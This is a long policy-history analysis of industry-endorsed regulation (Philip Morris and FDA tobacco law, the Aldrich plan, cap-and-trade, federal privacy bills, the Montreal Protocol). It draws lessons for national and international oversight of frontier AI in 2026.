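Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, accepted regulation in principle but opposed the bill that emerged. Because Philip Morris had about half the cigarette market, it needed advertising less than they did, so limits on advertising could preserve its lead. Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Health groups opposed the early drafts because they thought a weak law would be worse than none. Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids did not both announce support for the same text until May 2004, after months of negotiation.

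That agreement did not produce a law for another five years. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* records that the Senate voted 78 to 15 in 2004 to add the bill to a tax package, but House negotiators removed it. The House passed a later version 326 to 102 in July 2008, but the Senate never took it up. By then the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* had threatened a veto. It argued that people might think cigarettes were safe if the FDA regulated them, that the agency lacked the expertise, and that the fees funding the work would be a tax falling mainly on poorer smokers.

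Barack Obama, who became president in January 2009, supported the bill. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the House gave it final approval in June by 307 votes to 97, the day after the Senate passed it. This was about nine years after Philip Morris began asking for regulation.

#### How much of its plan did Philip Morris get?

The act let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, restrict their marketing and require approval for many new ones. Manufacturers had to register, accept inspections and pay fees to fund the regulator. The table compares some of the act's terms with what Philip Morris wanted in 2001.

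| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | What the act said |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | No power to ban cigarettes or remove all nicotine | The FDA has neither power |
| Ingredients | No changes that would spoil the taste for adults | The FDA can order changes to protect public health, with no exception for taste |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Pictures and text, on half of the front and back |
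| "Light" cigarettes | Keep the label | Banned unless the FDA approves the claim |
| Reduced-risk products | Judge them by their effect on individual smokers | Also judge their effect on the whole population |

Philip Morris got its most important protection, a guarantee that the FDA could not ban cigarettes altogether, but lost much of the rest of what it had asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* reports that the bill banned every flavouring in cigarettes except menthol, and that this exception was widely seen as a concession to win the company's support. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of the market. Philip Morris kept supporting the bill even after its terms became tougher, a test no AI company has yet faced in Congress.

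#### Who was responsible for the act?

Henry Waxman, the bill's sponsor in the House, called it the "last gasp" of the tobacco industry's efforts to protect its profits. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* objected that the president was claiming victory over an industry whose largest company was on his side.

Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, criticised the act from the opposite political direction. They accepted that it had many strengths but thought health groups had conceded too much. The act gave the tobacco industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee and stopped states from setting their own product standards. They also argued that the two sides had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and that health groups should have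 asked for more after the 2008 election. Health groups might have won more by reopening the text, but they could also have lost the support of Philip Morris, and nobody knows how many votes they would have lost as a result.

The change of president best fits the timing of the bill's passage in 2009. The bill had more votes in the House in 2008 than in 2009, but in 2009 its supporters no longer had to worry about a veto. The company's support helped to divide the industry, and the Associated Press (2009) stressed the years of campaigning by anti-smoking groups, but both had been in place since 2004, so neither explains why the bill passed when it did. There was no single disaster either, although smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

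#### What the FDA has done with its powers

The record is mixed. The clearest failure is the graphic warnings on cigarettes, which Congress ordered 17 years ago and American packs still don't carry. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, a court struck down the FDA's first set in 2012, and manufacturers used further lawsuits to delay a second set, completed in 2020. Another appeals court upheld the delay in August 2026, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

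The FDA has also had difficulty reviewing new products. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) described a huge backlog of applications for nicotine products, which the agency routinely failed to decide by the legal deadline. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA* (2026) announced that a coalition of health groups, doctors and parents had sued the agency in July for letting companies sell products it had not authorised. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that looser rules could bring hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches to market. An agency can therefore have the legal power to approve products and still fail to use it in time, and AI models are likely to change even faster than nicotine products.

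Smoking fell from about 21% of American adults in 2009 to about 11% in 2023. But it had been falling for decades before the act, and taxes, indoor smoking bans and e-cigarettes all contributed, so the decline is weak evidence of the FDA's effect.

### Which causes recur?

| Possible cause | Radio | Aviation | Electricity | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry support | Broad | Broad | Broad | The largest company, against its main rivals |
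| Disaster | None | An airship crash, 8 months before the act | A blackout, 2 years before | None |
| Court ruling | 10 months before | None | None | 9 years before |
| New party in power | No | No | No | Congress in 2007, the presidency in 2009 |
| Organised public campaign | Minor | Minor | Minor | Major |

None of the other causes appears in every case. We can't tell from these four cases how often such requests fail, because all of them ended in a law. But they do suggest that an industry can help legislators long after its lobbying seems to have failed. After the blackout, Congress could use NERC's text instead of spending years designing a new system. The three AI laboratories have no agreed text to offer.

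The radio and tobacco cases suggest that a company's request for regulation is likely to be urgent when it can't do business without a regulator. In both cases, a court ruled that the government lacked the power to regulate. Congress granted that power in ten months for radio but took nine years for tobacco. Broadcasters couldn't reach their listeners without a regulator, whereas cigarette companies could keep selling. AI companies may sincerely want oversight, but like cigarette companies, they can release and sell their products without it.

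The companies that oppose an AI regulator also have more influence over the president than Reynolds and Lorillard appear to have had over Obama. In all four cases, the president in office at the end was willing to sign. That mattered for the tobacco bill, which did not get past Bush's veto threat despite a House majority of more than three to one. If AI oversight follows the same course, the three laboratories could wait until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

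## When has an industry-endorsed plan failed to become law?

Bankers, industrial companies and technology companies have also asked Congress to regulate their own business and failed to get the law they endorsed. The bankers came closest, because two years after they approved a plan for a central reserve association, Congress adopted much of the plan's design but put public officials in charge. Congress has still not enacted the cap on greenhouse gases that industrial companies began asking for in 2007 or the federal privacy law that technology companies began asking for in 2018.

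### The bankers' plan and the Federal Reserve Act

The United States had no central bank in 1907, when a financial panic led depositors to withdraw their money. Each bank hoarded cash to protect itself, which worsened the shortage, and the financier J. P. Morgan had to organise a rescue. Congress then created a National Monetary Commission, led by Nelson Aldrich, a Republican senator from Rhode Island. The commission spent four years studying banking systems at home and abroad and filled nearly fifty volumes, according to *Plan Of National Monetary Commission*.

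In November 1910 Aldrich took the banker Paul Warburg and several other financiers to a private club on Jekyll Island, Georgia, where they met in secret for several days and drafted the first version of a plan (Financial History, 2015). Aldrich presented an outline to the commission in January 1911, in *Suggested Plan for Monetary Legislation*. He proposed a reserve association that would act as the government's banker and work through 15 connected regional banks. A bank short of cash could exchange its sound short-term business loans for money from the association, so it would not have to turn away depositors.

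The American Bankers Association and many chambers of commerce endorsed an amended version later that year. The commission sent Congress a bill in January 1912, but it never got out of a House committee.

Aldrich's plan failed partly because it looked like Wall Street's. The Boston Fed, one of the regional banks Congress later created, says progressives believed that anything Aldrich and the bankers supported would serve bankers rather than the public. Aldrich was a poor choice of sponsor because his daughter had married John D. Rockefeller Jr. In 1912 a House committee was also investigating whether a "money trust" of New York financiers controlled American credit. The Jekyll Island meeting can't have added to the suspicion, because the press didn't report it until 1916.

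The plan was also a Republican senator's bill, and Democrats had controlled the House since 1911. John Steele Gordon, writing in the bankers' association's journal, notes that the Democrats and Theodore Roosevelt's Progressives both opposed it in their 1912 platforms. He adds that they wanted a government-owned central bank, but this overstates the Democrats' position, since their platform condemned both the Aldrich bill and a central bank. Their dislike of central banks went back to Andrew Jackson, so they might have rejected the plan whoever had written it.

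Woodrow Wilson won the presidency for the Democrats that November and signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913. The table compares the Act with the Aldrich plan.

| Feature | Aldrich plan | Federal Reserve Act |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One association with 15 regional branches | 12 regional Reserve Banks |
| Ownership | Member banks | Member banks |
| Main tool | Cash for members in exchange for short-term business loans | The same |
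| Control at the centre | A board on which bankers chose most of the directors | A board of two government officials and five presidential appointees |
| Membership | Voluntary | Compulsory for nationally chartered banks |
| Paper money | A liability of the association | An obligation of the US government |

The provisions in the first three rows mostly follow Aldrich's plan. The bankers lost on the last three, and they fought hardest over the board. Carter Glass, who sponsored the bill in the House, recalled taking a group of bankers to the White House in June 1913 to ask for seats on it. Wilson asked them which civilised country let private interests sit on the government boards that controlled them, and nobody had an answer. He offered them an advisory council instead. That October the American Bankers Association came out against the bill, though Congress was about to enact much of what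 the association had asked for two years earlier.

Whether this was a defeat is debatable. The Cato Institute's *New York's Bank* treats the commission as a façade for an agenda that the big New York bankers had shaped. In its account, Aldrich's publicity campaign worked so well that the Democrats had to include similar provisions, and the new system did more to preserve New York's financial dominance than to prevent crises. Some evidence supports this view. The New York Reserve Bank led the system through the 1920s, and Congress did not move control firmly to Washington until 1935. But the bankers turned against the bill, so they evidently thought they had lost something important.

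The board of Demis Hassabis's AI standards body would have an independent majority, which partly answers the objection to Aldrich's plan. Wilson's board went further because its members were public officials, not just people from outside the industry. If a future Congress also wants a board of public officials, it could adopt the AI companies' testing system and keep the companies off the board.

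### The companies that asked for a limit on emissions

In January 2007, four environmental groups and ten companies, including General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and BP America, formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They asked Congress to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade the right to emit.

Under such a cap, the government decides how many tonnes the whole economy may emit in a year and issues that many allowances. A company must hold one allowance for every tonne it emits. Suppose one power plant can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne and another only for $60. If the first plant cuts an extra tonne and sells its spare allowance to the second for $40, each is $20 better off and total emissions don't change. The companies in USCAP expected some kind of regulation eventually and preferred this kind. They also had a strong interest in who would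 get free allowances.

Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used much of USCAP's 2009 blueprint in their House bill. The bill would have given away about 85% of the allowances in its early years, many of them to utilities and heavy industry. The House passed it 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats against.

American businesses were divided over the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it, and several companies, including Apple, left the Chamber over its position on climate policy. Conservative groups campaigned against the bill as an energy tax. In February 2010, BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP. The two oil companies said that the bills in Congress treated their industry unfairly. They had asked for a cap but would not support the one on offer. Philip Morris, by contrast, kept supporting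 its tobacco bill after the terms got worse.

Democrats held 60 Senate seats for part of this period, but several of them came from coal or manufacturing states and would not support a cap. Three senators tried to win Republican votes by adding more offshore oil drilling to the bill. On 20 April 2010, a rig that BP was leasing exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Coastal Democrats could hardly vote for more drilling after that. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican in the talks, pulled out within days, citing a dispute over immigration. In July the Democratic leaders gave up, and the Senate never voted on a cap.

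The 2003 blackout helped the electricity bill because the bill dealt with what had gone wrong, whereas the oil spill hurt the climate compromise because the compromise included more offshore drilling. So an AI accident might not help a pending bill. If the bill traded weaker rules on some AI systems for stricter rules on others, and a system under the weaker rules caused the accident, the bargain could collapse.

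### Skocpol's explanation and the replies

The best-known account of the defeat is *Naming the Problem* (2013) by Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard. She argues that USCAP put its effort into bargaining in Washington when it should have been organising supporters around the country. The bargaining depended on business to bring in Republican votes, which were needed to replace those of Democrats from fossil-fuel states (Harvard Magazine, *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*, 2013), but the votes didn't come. In Skocpol's account, Republican activists and voters had been turning against climate policy since about 2007, and Republican legislators had more reason to fear them than to fear disappointing chief executives.

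Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the one for health care, which produced a law in March 2010. Health reformers bargained with industry too, but they also had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and activist groups that organised in many states and kept pressure on Democrats from the left. She thought climate campaigners needed a similar coalition and a policy that gave ordinary people a visible benefit. She favoured returning the revenue from emission permits to citizens.

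Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* argued that Skocpol had read too much into a narrow defeat. It said that without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at a different time, the bill would have passed and everyone would have praised USCAP's strategy.

The point about the filibuster is plausible, since 51 votes are much easier to find than 60. But Democratic senators had helped keep that obstacle in place. In April 2009, 26 of them voted with Republicans against letting a cap pass by simple majority through reconciliation. Some may just have disliked the procedure. Others came from states where a cap was unpopular, and they might not have voted for one even if it had needed only 51 votes.

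The recession is a weaker explanation, because the health law passed during the same one. Skocpol discusses both the downturn and President Obama's leadership under the heading "Beyond Easy Answers". But the climate bill was harder to sell in a recession, because it threatened to raise people's fuel bills, while the health law offered them insurance. Better organising might therefore not have been enough.

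The climate activist Bill McKibben wrote in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that getting a policy through Congress was "at best half the battle". He argued that a partial health reform still helps the people it covers, but after years of delay a small price on carbon would no longer do enough to limit warming. A supporter of the House bill could answer that Congress can tighten an emissions cap once it exists. A similar disagreement divides people who would accept a weak AI regulator now from those who would hold out for a strong one.

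Two campaigns are too few to prove that organising makes the difference, but the replies don't contradict Skocpol on the narrower question of how much company support helped. Supporters needed Republican votes because of the filibuster, and Skocpol explains why companies couldn't deliver them. USCAP included some of the most powerful companies in the country, yet only eight House Republicans voted for the cap it supported.

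### The privacy law that technology companies wanted

The European Union's data protection rules took effect in May 2018, and California passed its own privacy law the next month. In September, representatives of Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Google and Twitter told a Senate committee they would support a federal law. A year later, 51 chief executives asked for one in a letter from the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single standard that would replace state laws as something the industry had wanted for a decade.

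Cameron Kerry, a privacy specialist at Brookings, recounts most of what happened next in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026). In 2019 he had sorted the disputed issues by how complex they were and how far people disagreed. Two were simple to draft but very hard to agree on: pre-emption of state laws, and whether individuals could sue companies that broke the law or would have to rely on officials to enforce it. He expected both to be settled last, by political choice. In 2020 he and his colleagues proposed a bargain in which companies would get broad pre-emption and consumers would get strong protections, including some right to sue.

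Congress came closest to that bargain in 2022, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Three of the four leaders of the responsible House and Senate committees agreed on it, but Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, did not. On 20 July the House committee approved the bill 53–2, with both votes against coming from California Democrats. A coalition of 48 advocacy groups asked Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, to hold a full House vote. She refused because California's leaders objected to losing parts of their state's law.

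The companies were less united on this bill than they had been on the idea of a federal law. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had asked for such a law in 2018, opposed the bill, partly because it allowed some private lawsuits. But it was Pelosi who stopped it. Kerry spoke to influential California members who would have defied her if the bill had reached the floor, so it might well have passed the House, but it would then have had to get past Cantwell in the Senate.

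Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then led the House committee, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. A subcommittee approved it in May. Some Republicans disliked its ban on discriminatory uses of personal data, so McMorris Rodgers removed the ban, and many of the groups that had supported the bill withdrew. Ted Cruz opposed private lawsuits. Republican leaders indicated that they would not take the bill up, and the full committee never voted on it.

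In April 2026, House Republicans produced the SECURE Data Act without Democrats. The table draws on Kerry's account and on *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank that prefers the newest bill.

| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Private lawsuits | Limited | Limited | None |
| New protection against discrimination | Yes | Dropped during negotiations | No |
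| Limit on collecting data | What a product or service needs | What a product or service needs | What is relevant to purposes the company discloses |
| Furthest stage | Full House committee | House subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing, as of September |

The bill's terms moved towards what business wanted, but its chances of passing got worse. Duball, in *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*, reported that the Association of National Advertisers called the 2026 draft a "common-sense standard". Frank Pallone, the committee's leading Democrat, said it "protects corporations and their bottom line, not people's privacy". Supporters and critics disagreed about the limit on collecting data. If a company may collect whatever is relevant to the purposes it discloses, it can collect more by listing more purposes in its privacy policy. Caitriona Fitzgerald (2026), in *America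 needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it*, agreed that the country needed a federal law but wanted one that restricted collection directly. ITIF replies that states led by both parties have adopted similar terms and that stricter limits are costly.

All three bills also allowed something like the supervised self-regulation that AI companies have discussed. An outside organisation could write a code of conduct, and once a government agency had approved it, companies could use their adherence to it to show compliance with the law. The agency was the Federal Trade Commission in the first two bills and the Commerce Department in the third. None of the bills failed because of these provisions. Legislators can accept a role for industry codes without agreeing on state laws and lawsuits.

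At a hearing in June 2026, the House subcommittee split along party lines. The House passed a narrower bill on children's privacy and safety that month, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported that key senators already opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold technology companies accountable. By September, a privacy expert quoted in Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) called the chance of a comprehensive law that year "vanishingly small".

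The November elections made the 2026 draft's full pre-emption even less likely. Rijo expects no such law for at least two years. Pallone is in line to chair the House committee, and Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, lists federal privacy legislation among its possible priorities. But neither party can pass a privacy law without the other's votes, as ITIF pointed out in *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026). Kerry had hoped that a change of control might push both parties into a deal before the new Congress met, but Congress had not enacted a privacy law by early December.

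Delay has made the original bargain harder to reach. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the 2022 bill left committee, and Kerry counted about 20 by April 2026. More have followed, so many more legislators would now have to give up something their own state has passed in order to support a pre-emptive law. Some would still do so for a strong enough federal law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had been willing to accept pre-emption if the federal protections were at least as good as his state's. Only a few states have acted on frontier AI, which suggests that the companies could get pre-emption with fewer concessions now than in five years.

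### Seven requests compared

The table sets these three cases beside the four that produced a law. The years run from the industry's first clear endorsement.

| Case | Unity of the industry | Organised opponents | Triggering event | Years to a law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Broad | Few; the dispute was over who would regulate | A court ruling | 5 | Regulator created in 1927 |
| Aviation | Broad | Few; a military quarrel caused delay | An airship crash, indirectly | About 5 | Federal safety rules in 1926 |
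| Electricity | Broad | Few; other parts of the bill caused delay | A blackout | 6½ | Industry's text enacted in 2005 |
| Tobacco | Split | Rival manufacturers and the Bush White House | A new president | About 9 | Stricter law than the company first wanted, in 2009 |
| Banking | Broad | Democrats and Progressives | The panic of 1907, before the plan existed | None for the bankers' plan; 2 for its replacement | Public board, much of the bankers' machinery |
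| Climate | Split | Business lobbies and conservative groups | None that helped | None | Passed the House only |
| Privacy | Broad on the idea, split on the text | California's leaders; later, privacy groups | None | None after 8 | Passed a House committee only |

Opposition to a plan fits these outcomes better than industry unity does. The tobacco industry got a law even though it was divided, while the mostly united bankers did not get theirs. In radio, aviation and electricity, few people objected to regulation itself, and the delays came from arguments about other issues. In the banking, climate and privacy cases, people with power in Congress objected to central terms of the plan. AI oversight in 2026 looks more like the second group, and the president is also opposed.

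Four of the seven cases in the table succeeded, or 57%, but that figure depends on which cases were chosen, so it is not a reliable estimate of the odds of success. Adding the securities dealers and their Maloney Act would raise it to 63%.

Picking only well-known cases causes a further problem. A request that creates a federal agency gets into the history books, whereas one that a committee ignores leaves very little to write about. Let s be the true share of requests that succeed, and suppose a success is k times as likely as a failure to become well known. The share of successes among the well-known cases will then be

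ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If only a quarter of requests succeed and k is 4, this comes to 1/1.75, or 57% again. Nobody knows what k is. Successes can also be undercounted, because a government may grant a minor technical request that no historian notices. The failures people remember tend to be near misses, like a bill that passed the House by seven votes, so they may resemble successes more than ordinary failures do.

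Even if the seven cases had been drawn at random, they would be too few to estimate precisely how often industry-endorsed plans become law. With four successes in seven, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 90%. That calculation also assumes that every case had the same chance of success, which is implausible for requests made to Congress over more than a century. In 1913, for example, ordinary bills did not routinely need 60 votes in the Senate.

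The success rate also depends on how success is defined. It rises to 71% if the Federal Reserve Act counts because Congress kept so much of the bankers' design. It falls to 14% if success means a law close to a text the industry had already approved, since only the electricity case clearly qualifies.

Some of the failed plans may still become law. In July 2003, a month before the blackout, the utilities had been waiting more than four years for their reliability law, and an observer could reasonably have listed it with the climate bill's predecessors as an idea that Congress would never pass.

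## Can company support bring several governments into one regime?

Each request for regulation described so far went to a single national government. Regulating frontier AI takes more than one, because an American law can restrict US sales of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 but can't make its developer test it before releasing it in China.

Companies have helped bring governments together before. The chemical company DuPont publicly supported international limits on ozone-depleting chemicals a year before the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the American chemical industry helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the US government also wanted both treaties, and in 2026 it opposes one on AI.

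### What gets harder when a second government must agree

A government that slows its own companies has to worry that a rival will secretly carry on. Suppose that restraint on both sides is worth b to a government, that being overtaken by a cheating rival would cost it L, and that staying out of the agreement is worth zero. If p is the chance that the rival cheats without anyone noticing, joining makes sense only when

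(1 − p)b > pL, or p < b/(b + L).

If being overtaken would harm a government four times as much as restraint would benefit it, the government should join only if it thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below 20%. A company's willingness to admit foreign inspectors could change that estimate a lot, but its endorsement doesn't change it much.

Few governments will welcome those inspectors. Some data centres that train commercial models also serve armies and intelligence agencies, and an inspector who learns how a laboratory trained its latest model could save a foreign competitor months of work. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, also fit on a portable drive, so an inspector could steal the model itself, whereas an inspector at a chemical plant could steal a formula but not the plant.

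Funding is another problem. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide what counts as safe. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start, which might satisfy Japan but would do nothing to bring in China.

A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if every senator votes, which is seven more than it takes to end a filibuster. Presidents can make lesser agreements by themselves, but these can't give an inspector legal powers over a private company unless a statute already provides them.

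### The European Union legislated first

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the member governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. Companies influenced the drafting. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The final Act placed light duties on most models but kept the binding rules for the most powerful ones.

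The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. All the member governments then approved it, though it needed only a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the population. So 27 countries already belong to one frontier AI regime, and they do because they agreed decades earlier that a majority could bind the rest on rules for the common market, not because companies supported it. The United States, China and the EU have no such agreement with one another.

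The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. This system is much closer to the agency Dario Amodei proposed than to anything in American federal law.

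Companies could choose only how to comply with the Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that spells out the Act's general duties, and signatories can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal weakened the regime far less than a similar refusal would weaken a voluntary body such as SAFA.

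Company pressure may have had more effect on the timetable. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The following June the Parliament adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which moved most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the amendment also simplified duties for smaller organisations and tightened the rules on sexual deepfakes. The companies' letter doesn't fully explain the delay, because the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were also late.

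*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give Brussels more time. Even the delay helped frontier developers little, since the AI Office's powers over their models began on schedule.

### Britain tests and China directs

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its staff have tested frontier models from several American laboratories before release, but the laboratories give them access voluntarily. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It then postponed the bill more than once. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to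 AI companies.

This looks like the fear of falling behind, although Britain's only frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner. A British government might reasonably worry that a strict law would end the access its institute already has. But under the voluntary system, the government cannot compel a company that refuses access.

In China the state doesn't need its companies' agreement, at least formally. Since August 2023 a developer has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules took effect a year before the EU's broader *AI Act*, which the European Commission's page on the Act calls "the first-ever legal framework on AI". Much of the Chinese testing concerns political content, so it might not detect a model that could help with a biological weapon. Companies still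 have some influence. The final 2023 rules were softer than the draft, after developers objected that they could not guarantee the accuracy of all their training data.

Chinese officials have since paid more attention to catastrophic risk. On 14 September 2026 they released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updated its classification of risks and recommended countermeasures (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). On 3 November the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a system's whole life cycle (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). The promise will matter more than the framework if it leads to a binding law, because the framework only makes recommendations.

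China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, with an emphasis on giving poorer countries access to the technology. This differs considerably from the US-led forum that Sam Altman proposed a year later. Each plan would have the proposer's own country lead or at least host the new body, which gives the other side an obvious reason to decline.

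### The autumn of 2026

On 21 September a group of national leaders published a joint statement. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listed names from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, plus the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the count was 21 by the next day.

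The leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution, wording that commits nobody to anything. The institution could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models crossed a capability threshold. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China, which produce nearly all frontier models, were both missing.

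France then used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the meeting was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Altman, Amodei, the scientist Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke.

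Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a quick system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments and experts to share warnings, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to check what models can do. Neither asked the Council for an agency that could block a release. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

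The heads of two of the most valuable American AI companies asked the Council for international standards, and their own government rejected the idea at the same meeting. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

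China and Russia did not simply take the companies' side either. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony", and recommended open models. Russia's deputy ambassador said each country should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Zhang had reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to speak, but 尚 and 谭 name only the four speakers above as invited briefers. The industry's appeal therefore came from companies based in America. Chinese developers quite possibly agree with it, but they did not say so to the Council.

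Britain was more receptive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that the world could not leave the job to them. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards.

Three days after the meeting, American and Chinese statements confirmed that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session planned for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The channel would be useful in an emergency, but it doesn't oblige either side to test anything or admit anyone. The agreement does show that Trump objects to supervision, not to every agreement with China.

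#### The Paris declaration

On 9 November several governments and companies signed the same declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. An earlier Canadian list, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), had six countries and ten companies, so the membership was still changing.

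Parts of the declaration go further than the accord Trump signed in September. The signatories promise to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers promise a means of shutting down models within their control, even during training. Other parts are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep that promise without changing what it does. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and it is hard to disagree. Britain, for example, has promised strict compliance with official standards while it still depends on companies' goodwill for access.

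Cohere's signature is more encouraging. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had accused the big American laboratories of forming a cartel. He may find it easier to accept a text negotiated by governments than a body run by his competitors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further. On 24 November he asked for common methods of verification and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

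### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then argued for more than a decade that the evidence wasn't good enough. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

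In September 1986 the American CFC industry's lobby group accepted a limit on the growth of world production capacity, and within days DuPont supported a limit on worldwide emissions. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed a protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It would freeze the main CFCs at their 1986 level and then halve them by the end of the century.

DuPont had wanted a limit on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol went further and required a 50% cut. The company's support was one of several causes of the treaty.

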